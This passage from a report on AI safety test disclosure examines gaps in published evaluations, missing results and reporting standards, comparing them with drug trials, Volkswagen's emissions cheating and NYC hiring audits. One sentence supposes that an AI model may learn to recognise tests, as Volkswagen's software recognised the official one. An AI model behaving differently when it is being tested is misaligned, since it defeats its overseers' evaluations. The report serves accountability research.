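Companies sometimes interpret their results in ways that are inconvenient for them. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High although it lacked proof that the model had crossed the threshold. According to Fortune (2026), the rating led OpenAI to delay full access through its programming interface, which would have let customers use the model automatically and at scale, and to restrict the most sensitive uses to vetted security professionals. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 even though it had determined that the model did not cross the threshold requiring a similar analysis.

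A precautionary rating gives companies less reason to run weak tests, because an unclear result no longer counts as a pass. But this works only if the company recognises that the result is unclear, which it may not do after weak elicitation.

The precaution turned out to be justified with Astra. OpenAI tightened its controls on 7 August 2026, when it could not rule out Critical capability. On 1 September, after more tests, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. If it had waited for confirmation, it would have developed Astra under the old controls for another 25 days.

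## How complete is the published record of AI safety tests?

Most AI developers publish tests of what their models can do, but far fewer publish tests of the harm their models could cause. Published results also rarely include enough detail for anyone to repeat the test. Researchers can count these gaps fairly easily, but it is much harder to find out whether a company left out a result because it was bad. None of the studies below observed this directly for safety tests.

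### A hundred thousand results

The largest count comes from *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a tool that gathers published test results and flags missing information. In June 2026 the tool held about 102,000 results from 635 benchmarks and 5,816 models, contributed by 30 organisations. The results came from a community repository that draws partly on leaderboards, so the collection is not a full census. It over-represents English-language tests and the largest models.

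The study grouped the results into 50,461 entries, each combining a model, a benchmark and a metric, and found that 96.5 per cent lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For most tests, the basic settings were the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. Tests of agents, which carry out tasks using tools, also needed an evaluation plan and the limits on the run, but no entry for an agent test included either. These settings can change a result. For example, if the length limit is too short, a model may run out of room before it finishes reasoning and so look less dangerous than it is.

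In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained on average 0.0 per cent of the basic settings, compared with 16.6 per cent for the outsiders' entries. The developers' figure may be so low partly because of how the repository collects their scores. For instance, it might copy them from a chart and miss settings given elsewhere.

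Reuel and colleagues checked each benchmark against 28 items, such as its purpose, scoring rules and known limitations, and found a median completeness of 10.7 per cent, or three items out of 28. But the tool takes much of this information from automatically written summaries, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a summary scored 93 per cent and the rest 11 per cent. The overall median is therefore low mostly because two-thirds of the benchmarks had no summary yet, though some of them may have a thorough paper that the tool had not processed.

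Outsiders can rarely compare one tester's result with another's, because 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairings had results from only one party. Where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold in 94 of 181 groups, or 51.9 per cent. The share is only 7.2 per cent of all pairings with several reporters, apparently because most of those had no scores that the tool could compare. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, ranged from 84.7 to 98.9 per cent, and a company could truthfully cite any of them.

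Some of these disagreements may not be real. The threshold does not account for chance, and the software that matches differently spelled names matched only 77.4 per cent of benchmarks correctly in a check of 200. In one of the study's examples, two organisations reported scores of 20.9 and 61.8 per cent for Llama 3.2 on the same benchmark. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so they may have tested different models.

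All these figures cover benchmarks of every kind, including mathematics and programming. The study breaks down only one of its main findings by subject, the share of results that the developer alone had reported. This was 15.1 per cent for agent benchmarks, 12.5 per cent for general ones and 0.8 per cent for safety. The safety figure means that outsiders report on nearly all the public safety benchmarks in the collection, but companies base many of their safety decisions on private tests, such as OpenAI's simulated networks or Anthropic's trials with plans for biological weapons. Outsiders can't run these tests or report scores on them, and a collection built largely from public benchmarks will tend to miss them.

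Even full documentation would not show that a test measures what its name suggests. Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring What Matters* (2025) and found recurring problems in how designers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that it can be difficult to judge whether benchmarks are valid, although companies and governments rely partly on such tests when deciding whether a model should be released.

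### Counts of safety tests

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) counted safety tests more directly in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They asked 100 yes-or-no questions about what 13 companies disclosed about their main models as of May 2025. Two people scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. The companies could then respond to the scores.

| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
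|---|---|
| Tests of capabilities, published at release | 12 |
| Tests of risks, published at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the safeguard tests | 0 |

Four companies published risk tests at release (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI), and only IBM's could be repeated. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help to sell a model, while published risks could expose a company to lawsuits. This explanation is plausible, but the index can't show whether the other nine companies tested for risks and kept the results private or didn't test at all.

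The average score on the index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The drop exaggerates the decline in openness, because only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same and some of the others became stricter. The sample also changed. Still, some companies stopped disclosing information they used to publish.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine companies in six areas. One area was risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, elicitation, trials with people and outside testing. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. Each grade averages the experts' opinions and combines how much a company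 tests with how well it tests, so it is a poor substitute for a count of tests.

The evidence tables in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) give a better idea of which tests are missing. The July edition listed more than ten published tests of biological and chemical risk for Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek R1. But even a company that publishes many tests may leave out a whole type of risk. In the November edition, the institute noted that Anthropic had no tests for chemical risk for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

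The gaps are larger for agents, the products that many customers buy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Only four agents had safety tests of their own. Nearly all 30 were built on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so their makers may be relying on the model developers' tests. Those tests may not cover what a model can do once another company connects it to email, files or a payment system.

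Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that seven of nine model providers published numerical safety results and six compared versions. Their count is higher than the four out of 13 in the transparency index because they included only providers that had published some safety documentation and did not require results to appear on the day of release.

None of the nine providers published enough for an outsider to confirm that customers were using the model that had been safety-tested. DeepSeek, for instance, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it several times. Only one author did the scoring, but the other checked the evidence, and they searched for counterexamples whenever every provider scored zero on a question. These checks make the finding of "none" more convincing.

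### Late, missing and dropped results

Some safety reports come out after the model they describe. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, which critics said broke its public commitments. OpenAI's card for its Deep Research tool also came weeks late. Google later published a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Fortune, Google denied breaking its commitments and promised a fuller report once the final version of the model was widely available.

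Journalists found no report at all for some other models. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, and Fortune reported that the company claimed to have tested the model internally but gave no details. OpenAI did not publish a separate system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. These are prominent cases that reporters happened to notice, so they don't show how common late or missing reports are.

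A company can also mention a safety review without giving its results. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard test reports that is separate from Evaluation Cards, cites Google's announcement of Gemini Flash 2.0 as an example. The announcement mentioned a review by Google's safety committee but named no benchmarks and gave no concrete findings.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) has the best evidence on test results that developers report for one release but not the next. It scores 186 reports that developers published with their models, from 0 (no test reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the test). The scores cover seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, but not dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons.

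Meta reported tests for bias in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Across all developers, reporting on environmental costs fell markedly after the third quarter of 2023. But the overall average fluctuated, rising from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third, partly because different developers release models in different quarters.

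Developers can have a good reason to drop a test, such as when the strongest models have nearly mastered it. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no published scores on two such tests, MMLU (a general knowledge test) and MATH-500. Low scores are almost certainly not the reason. The study cautions that developers may omit other benchmarks because of cost or strategy. Near-perfect scores are a less reassuring reason to drop a test of dangerous knowledge, such as the biology questions that Anthropic retired, because they suggest that the model has that knowledge.

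Companies may drop details rather than whole tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. Contamination matters because a model that has seen a test's questions in training may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. No company in the 2025 transparency index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

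### What a missing result can prove

When Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro finally appeared, it lacked important safety results. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US think tank, wrote on social media that this suggested Google had not finished its testing. According to Fortune, he also thought Google might have finished and decided to wait for the full release to publish the results. A missing result can also mean that a model failed the test or that the company is withholding the result because it would help attackers, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct.

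Even when developers publish far more of their passes than their failures, a missing result may be weak evidence that a model failed. Suppose developers release 1,000 models and run a particular safety test on 600 of them, of which 420 pass and 180 fail. They publish 90 per cent of the passes but only 20 per cent of the failures. That leaves 586 models with no published result: 400 untested, 42 that passed and 144 that failed. A reader who assumed that all 586 had failed would be wrong about three-quarters of the time.

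If the reader knows that the developer ran the test, the 400 untested models can be excluded. Of the remaining 186, 144 failed, so the chance that a missing result was a failure rises from 25 to 77 per cent. On this reasoning, if xAI's claim to have tested Grok 4 was true, its missing results were more worrying than those of a company that had never claimed to test. A test that a company stops reporting is also more suspicious than one it never reported, since the company evidently knew how to run it.

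If developers withheld every result on biological weapons for security reasons, good or bad, readers who knew a test had been run still couldn't tell whether the model had passed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that redactions should protect sensitive information without hiding findings merely because they are unfavourable. Readers of a redacted report can't check whether it meets this standard, so somebody else has to see the original.

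It is easier to tell that a document is missing when the law says who must publish it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported 39 summaries and about 20 models that appeared to lack one. These summaries do not concern safety tests, but the count shows that outsiders can estimate how many legally required documents are missing, even if they can't tell why.

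Researchers could use several methods to separate the possible explanations:

| Method | Did the company run the test? | Did the model fail? | Why is the result missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company registers its tests in advance | Shows only that it planned to | Not unless it must also publish results | No |
| An outsider inspects the full test logs | Yes, if the logs are complete | Yes | Partly, from dated decisions and messages |
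| An outsider runs the missing test | No | Yes, for the version tested | No |
| A researcher compares successive system cards | Only for earlier models | No | Only if the company explains the change |

Running the missing test is the only one of these methods that can show, without the company's help, whether a model fails, but it works only for public tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers had terms of service restricting benchmarking or certain competitive uses in ways that might discourage outside testing. If a provider has changed the model since its own tests without disclosing it, a different score proves little about the company's original result.

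None of these studies compared a developer's full internal list of safety tests with what it published. The study of Chatbot Arena found that companies tested several private variants and published the score they preferred, but those scores measured users' preferences rather than safety.

The closest evidence of selection in reporting on harm comes from ten interviews that Reuel and colleagues conducted with model developers in September 2025. One interviewee said that companies do not want to look bad on the environment, "so they just don't report anything". Another said that developers often run tests only if the tests help sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulation. These are opinions about social-impact tests from a small, anonymous group. They make deliberate omission a more credible explanation, but they don't include an example of a failed test that a company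 hid.

Researchers could learn more from public documents than they have so far. *Silent Revision* (2026) tracks versions of companies' safety policies and compares each change with the company's account of it, which can reveal changes the company did not mention. Researchers could do the same with system cards, listing every test that disappears and checking whether the developer gave a reason. This would still miss a test that a company ran, failed and never mentioned.

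## Have disclosure rules reduced selective testing in other fields?

Disclosure rules have had mixed results in other fields. Large heart trials reported far fewer successes once researchers had to name their main measure of success in advance, but medical papers still often drop or add measures without saying so. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed a laboratory test for years before researchers measured their exhaust on the road and found that it exceeded the limits. New York City requires employers to publish audits of their hiring software, but very few have done so, partly because employers decide whether the law applies to them.

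### Drug trials

A drug trial usually measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. Researchers are supposed to choose one or two primary outcomes in advance and judge the treatment by those. Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from the planned ones without saying so. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a trial measures 14 unrelated outcomes, each with a 2.5 per cent chance of showing a statistically significant benefit by luck. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.975¹⁴, or about 30 per cent, and researchers who choose their primary outcome afterwards can then report that one as evidence that the drug works.

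Trial registration is meant to prevent this. Before a trial starts, researchers enter its design and the outcomes it will measure in a public, dated register, so that anyone can later compare the plan with the published paper. A 1997 US law created one such register, ClinicalTrials.gov, and in the following decade many major journals began to require registration.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8 per cent) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

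That clean split is also the study's main weakness, because it makes the effect of registration impossible to separate from other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some alternative explanations. For instance, the later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with an effective rival instead of a placebo. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing and running trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their study does not allow causal conclusions.

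A change in what the trials measured does not seem to explain the drop. Many of the earlier trials had primary outcomes such as blood pressure or artery width, which a drug can often improve without preventing any deaths. But according to the study's tables, 7 of the 14 earlier trials that used deaths or serious illness as the primary outcome found a benefit, compared with only 1 of the 21 later trials that did so.

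The other outcomes in the later trials provide the best evidence that registration mattered. Twelve of the 25 reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to present that measure as the primary outcome, nearly half of the later trials could have claimed success, which is close to the earlier rate. Low success rates are also common among very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in only 33 of 120 such trials.

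Registration does not make researchers follow their plans. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each of the 67 papers with the plan that its researchers had recorded before the trial began, and found undeclared discrepancies in 58. The papers left out 19 of 97 planned primary outcomes and 367 of 818 planned secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without saying that these were new. (An earlier tally from the same project, cited in *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, was slightly different, with 354 outcomes dropped and 357 added.)

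Goldacre's team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Editors at the *New England Journal* said that any interested reader could compare the paper with the plan, but this took the team one to seven hours per trial.

Editors at another of the journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, objected that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Plans do sometimes need to change, but Goldacre and colleagues had counted any openly declared change as correct reporting. They added two outcomes to their own study after it had begun, and said so in the paper.

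A fairer criticism is that the count gives equal weight to trivial and serious omissions. The team did not judge whether the discrepancies made treatments look better than they were. An earlier review they cite found eight studies of this question, in which outcome switching favoured significant results in about half the trials.

### Diesel cars

A car has to pass an emissions test before regulators in the US or Europe approve it for sale. For many years the test took place only in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. This made results comparable between cars, but it meant every manufacturer knew in advance exactly what the test would involve.

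Volkswagen used this knowledge to cheat. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, software in the company's diesel cars tracked steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the official test, the software ran the emissions controls fully. The laboratory readings were accurate, but on the road the software weakened the controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

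US rules already required carmakers to disclose software that reduces the effectiveness of emissions controls, but Volkswagen had not disclosed its software. The evidence came from outside the approval system, in a study published in 2014 by West Virginia University researchers for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. The researchers fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in laboratory tests on rollers. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road, which showed that a diesel could do so.

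Volkswagen blamed the measurements on technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that California's regulator found did little good. The company admitted the cheating in September 2015, only after US regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

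Regulators then made their tests harder to predict. The US agency told carmakers it might test cars under any conditions drivers could reasonably be expected to meet. The EU added a road test, which applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars two years later. Traffic, hills and weather make each drive slightly different, so software cannot recognise the test from one fixed pattern. The EU at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and later reduced this to 1.43.

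Roadside sensors have since recorded much lower emissions from diesel cars approved under the new rules. As with the heart trials, other things changed at the same time, including the technology and the threat of prosecution. Carmakers also know the range of temperatures, altitudes and speeds the road test allows, and can still design for that range.

### Hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 30 per cent of white applicants and 21 per cent of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 21/30, or 0.7. Under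 a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply.

Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each one. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

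These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Of two employers using identical software, only one might need an audit. If the law covered 10 per cent of the 391 employers, the 18 reports would mean that nearly half had complied. If it covered 60 per cent, only about 8 per cent had. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

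Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report breaks the law. This is partly because of the law's definition. People who knew how the law was drafted told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), for *Auditing Work*, that lobbying by software vendors and large employers had weakened the definition.

Some employers apparently hid results. Several auditors said that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to post the results. These accounts are secondhand and include no count, but they are more direct evidence of suppressed results than any published about AI safety tests. The employers may have had a sound financial reason. The city can fine them up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing one, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a more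 expensive discrimination case. An employer that thought it had a 5 per cent chance of paying the full fine would expect silence to cost about $27,000 a year.

Some bad results were still published. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits published by November 2024 and found that 53 per cent included at least one ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only 9 such ratios among 386. The two findings are closer than they look, because the first is a share of audits and the second a share of ratios, and one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

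The published audits often revealed little about how a tool treated real applicants. Some auditors used randomly generated scores instead of real ones. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. For audits that reported how many such applicants there were, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all of those applicants belonged to the group in question. Under a less extreme assumption, the figure was 28 per cent.

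The law also left auditors a lot of freedom in choosing data. Cen and Alur (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024) note that an audit may exclude some historical data, such as particular time periods, if the choice is disclosed. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that somebody acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

Enforcement was weak too. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints and had not received many, according to the *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025). Mayuga also told the city council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed. An audit published by New York's State Comptroller in December 2025 suggested another reason for the lack of complaints. When state auditors called the city's hotline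 about hiring software, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department had also reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The auditors called the enforcement "ineffective", and the department agreed to most of their recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the department had since gained a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and that algorithmic decision-making was an early focus.

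### Conditions that made disclosure work

Three cases can't prove which rules work best, but they do suggest what disclosure needs in order to catch selective testing.

Outsiders need a dated plan to tell whether something is missing. Goldacre's team could count dropped outcomes only because researchers had listed them beforehand. There also has to be only one plan. For one trial, the team found three different sets of outcomes in two registers and a protocol from the same period, which would let a researcher choose whichever set suited the results. New York had no equivalent list of employers that used hiring software. If every large employer had to file a statement each year, even to say that it used no such tool, failing to file would be a clear breach.

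Someone with the right skills also has to compare the plan with the report. Checking 67 trials at an average of four hours each takes about 270 hours, which few readers would spend. The state auditors' review shows that giving the job to an official body is not enough if its staff lack the expertise or don't follow a proper procedure.

The road measurements revealed what comparing documents could not have, because Volkswagen's test records agreed with its official results. The researchers did not need the company's cooperation, since they could get the cars and choose where to drive them. Auditors of hiring software, by contrast, had to ask vendors for data, and some struggled to get it.

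Finally, withholding results has to have worse consequences than disclosing them. Volkswagen held out for more than a year after the road study and admitted what it had done when it could not get its new models approved. Medical journals can similarly refuse to publish a paper until its authors explain every change to the plan, but the five that Goldacre's team studied often did not do so. New York's fines may have been too small and too unlikely to outweigh the risk of a lawsuit.

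### Where the likeness to AI testing breaks down

Drug trials move slowly enough for a plan to stay relevant. One group of heart trials in Kaplan and Irvin's study began in 2000 and reported between 2008 and 2010. AI developers may replace a model within months and keep changing it while they test it, so a plan written at the start could describe tests that no longer suit the model they release. Drug researchers declare changes to their plans, and AI developers could do the same, though they would have to do it much more often.

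A plan to measure blood pressure can be published without harm, but publishing the questions in a test about biological weapons might help an attacker, and a developer could train a model on them to improve its score. The developer could instead give the dated plan to a regulator in confidence, but the public would then have to trust the regulator to compare it with the reported results.

Surprise tests are also harder to arrange for AI. Anyone can rent a car, but the public cannot get a model without its safeguards, and some providers' terms restrict outside testing. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the test, while an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. An outside tester may therefore need to make the test look like ordinary use, as well as keeping it secret from the company.

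The biggest difference may be what the tests measure. Deaths and nitrogen oxides are the harms regulators want to reduce, or close to them, and people broadly agree on how to measure them. Many AI safety tests measure only proxies for harm, so a developer could register a test, run it as planned and publish every score, and readers might still not know how dangerous the model was.

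## What must a compliance claim disclose before others can check it?

To check a compliance claim, an outsider needs a list of every test the company planned or ran for it, with each test's dated pass mark and either its result or a reason why there is none. Researchers and governments have proposed several reporting standards for AI tests, and a company that followed them would reveal many of the choices that can turn a weak result into a pass. But these standards mostly cover tests the company has decided to report, so it could follow them closely and still leave out a test that its model failed.

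### What STREAM requires

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Readers can use the criteria to grade a system card. For each criterion, the card gets 1 point if it has all or most of the required information, half a point if it meets a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so a single test rarely has to meet all 28.

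One of the six groups of criteria covers threat relevance. It requires the company to explain who might misuse the model and how the test relates to that danger, and to give a sample question. For full marks, the company must also state which scores would rule the dangerous ability in or out, and whether it chose them before or after the test. One of STREAM's invented examples is a multiple-choice quiz on laboratory problems, on which a novice scores 60 per cent. Answering the quiz is much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60 almost certainly lacks expert skill. A higher score only means that more testing is needed. A company that had announced this in advance could not later call 65 per cent a pass.

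The disclosures on test construction and grading cover the number of questions, the answer key and the graders. If the company used only part of a benchmark, it must give the size of the full set and explain how it picked the questions. If an AI model graded the answers, the company must name the model and report how closely it agreed with human graders, or explain why nobody checked.

Under model elicitation, the company states which version it tested and whether customers get the same one. If they don't, it estimates how much the two differ in ability. It also lists the safeguards that were active and describes how hard the testers tried to get around them. Hours of work are more informative than a statement that the company "attempted jailbreaks". To describe the elicitation itself, the company has to include the prompts, tools, any extra training and the limits on time and length.

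Model performance covers the scores, their uncertainty and the number of complete runs. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and maximum scores to usually be the most useful. The company must also report results from important variations in the test, such as different safeguards or tools, or state that it tried none. In another invented example, a model averages 47.3 per cent under standard conditions and 63.7 per cent with extra software, higher limits and the best of five answers. If the threshold were 60 per cent, the company could pass or fail the model by choosing which result to publish.

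The criteria on baselines call for a company to compare its model with human experts and report how it recruited and paid them, or to explain why it made no such comparison. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing a model only with other models is risky, because each new model can look like a small step while the whole series becomes dangerous. OpenAI's explanation of why GPT-5.3-Codex fell short of a mid-career research engineer had this weakness.

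The last group, on interpretation, requires the company to state its conclusion, the evidence behind it and the results that would have overturned it. For full marks, the company must also state whether it registered this interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. In STREAM's example, the model moves to a higher risk level if at least three of five warning signs appear. The signs include a score above the human expert average on at least two benchmarks and a success rate of 40 per cent or more for attacks on the safeguards. A reader with the full list and the results could check the company's conclusion by counting how many signs appeared.

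STREAM grades only how tests are reported, so a company could get full marks for thoroughly describing a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues caution against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe. This limit is reasonable because a reader who can see that a test was too easy can discount it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares recent system cards with STREAM, argues that fuller reporting would let more experts suggest improvements to the tests.

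Missing tests are a more serious problem. A grader can score only the tests that appear in the system card, so leaving one out doesn't lower the company's score. The criterion on variations helps a little, since a company that tried one and denied it would be making a false statement, not just omitting it. But a company that reported one variation and hid another would appear to comply. STREAM also requires a brief description of other important evidence, and its sample text mentions 12 threat scenarios under the label "unreported internal testing". However, the company decides which evidence is important, and no criterion requires it to say how many tests it ran in total.

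### The auditor, the unreported runs and official guidance

STREAM covers the test in much more detail than it covers the people who ran it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding this context to reports through an audit card, which covers who the auditors were, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Suppose two auditors each report that they found no way past an assistant's filters. One had two days with the public version, while the other had two months and could inspect the filters. The second result is much stronger evidence, but readers can see this only if the reports state how much time and access each auditor had.

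Audit cards also state what would make the findings out of date, such as substantial further training or a new use for the system. This would make it harder for a company to use an outdated audit to support a claim about its current system.

When Staufer and colleagues scored 20 existing evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on each feature, the averages were lowest for access and resources (0.35) and for the selection and payment of auditors (0.15). As with STREAM, these scores measure only reporting. A report that disclosed and justified the lack of a review process would get full marks for review. An audit card also describes only one audit, so a company that hired two auditors could publish a complete card for the more favorable audit without mentioning the other.

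Evaluation Cards, the tool behind the count of about 102,000 published results, comes closer to dealing with unreported tests. Reuel and colleagues based it on a longer reporting framework drawn from 52 papers. The framework includes these questions:

- Did the evaluator run the test on earlier versions of the model without reporting it?
- Do the reported results come from a different version than the released one?
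- What legal or strategic limits prevented publication, and how has the evaluator dealt with the risk of selective reporting?
- How did the tests depart from the plan, when and why?
- Is there a verifiable commitment to any private test plan, such as a published hash (a short code calculated from the file)?

Honest answers would expose most selective testing. But the public tool leaves out decisions about the testing process, because Reuel and colleagues included only information likely to appear in published documents. They did so because earlier schemes that made evaluators fill in forms by hand were not widely used. The tool does have a field for a link to a preregistration, which is a test plan registered in advance, but that field was filled in for 0.0 per cent of benchmarks. The answers most relevant to selective testing are therefore the hardest to find in published documents.

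US government guidance is still developing. In January 2026, NIST announced a first public draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft groups its practices into three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It is mainly for technical staff, and NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every testing need. Because the guidance is voluntary, it can't oblige a company to reveal a test it would rather not disclose.

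Advice from other governments is similar. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government page, recommends that evaluators state a test's purpose and method, the configuration they tested, and the uncertainty and limits of the result. Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, covers automated tests but excludes attacks on safeguards and, for the most part, tests of agents. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so it does not help evaluators decide whether a score is good enough, and a compliance claim depends on that decision.

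### A minimum disclosure

Together, these proposals cover nearly everything an outsider needs to check a claim. The main item missing is a test inventory, a list of every test planned or run for the claim, including any the company failed, abandoned or left unpublished. The table below lists the minimum disclosure and the choices each item would reveal.

| Item | What the company would disclose | Choice it exposes |
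|---|---|---|
| Scope | The product, version, safeguards, languages and uses covered, and what would make the claim lapse | Testing one version or setting and advertising another |
| Full test inventory | Every test planned or run since a stated date, with the number of runs and the model versions tested | Leaving out risks, benchmarks, versions or runs with bad results |
| Procedure | How it chose the questions, and the prompts, tools, attempts and graders it used | Easy subsets, weak elicitation and lenient grading |
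| Threshold | The pass mark, the date and reason for setting it, and any earlier pass marks | Moving the threshold after seeing the results |
| Results | Every result with its uncertainty, broken down by type of risk | Publishing the best run, or an average that hides a failure |
| Omissions | Each missing result or detail, with the reason and the date of the decision | Declaring a bad result irrelevant or secret |
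| Deviations | Each change from the plan, and whether the company had seen any results when it made the change | Stopping early, discarding runs or swapping tests |
| Who checked | The reviewer's name, how the company chose and paid them, and what they could and could not see | Presenting an internal or narrow review as a full independent one |

The hardest part of disclosing tests is deciding what counts as one. Large developers run automated checks throughout training, and listing each one separately would make the important results hard to find. A workable rule would be to include any test whose result the company could have cited to support the claim, and to group repeated runs. One line might read "weapons requests in English: 214 runs on 31 versions, March to May", with a link to the scores.

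Engineers also need trial runs to fix faulty questions and software. But a company could relabel a failed run as a trial, so the inventory should include trial runs too. Every run after the plan's date should count as a real test unless the company explains why it doesn't.

Reporting uncertainty can be simple. A small company could publish the number of harmful answers and the number of requests, from which a reader can calculate a rough range. NIST AI 800-3, a companion publication, describes a more advanced method that uses generalised linear mixed models, which can allow for differences in difficulty between questions. It illustrates the method with results from 22 models on three benchmarks and finds that the method often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

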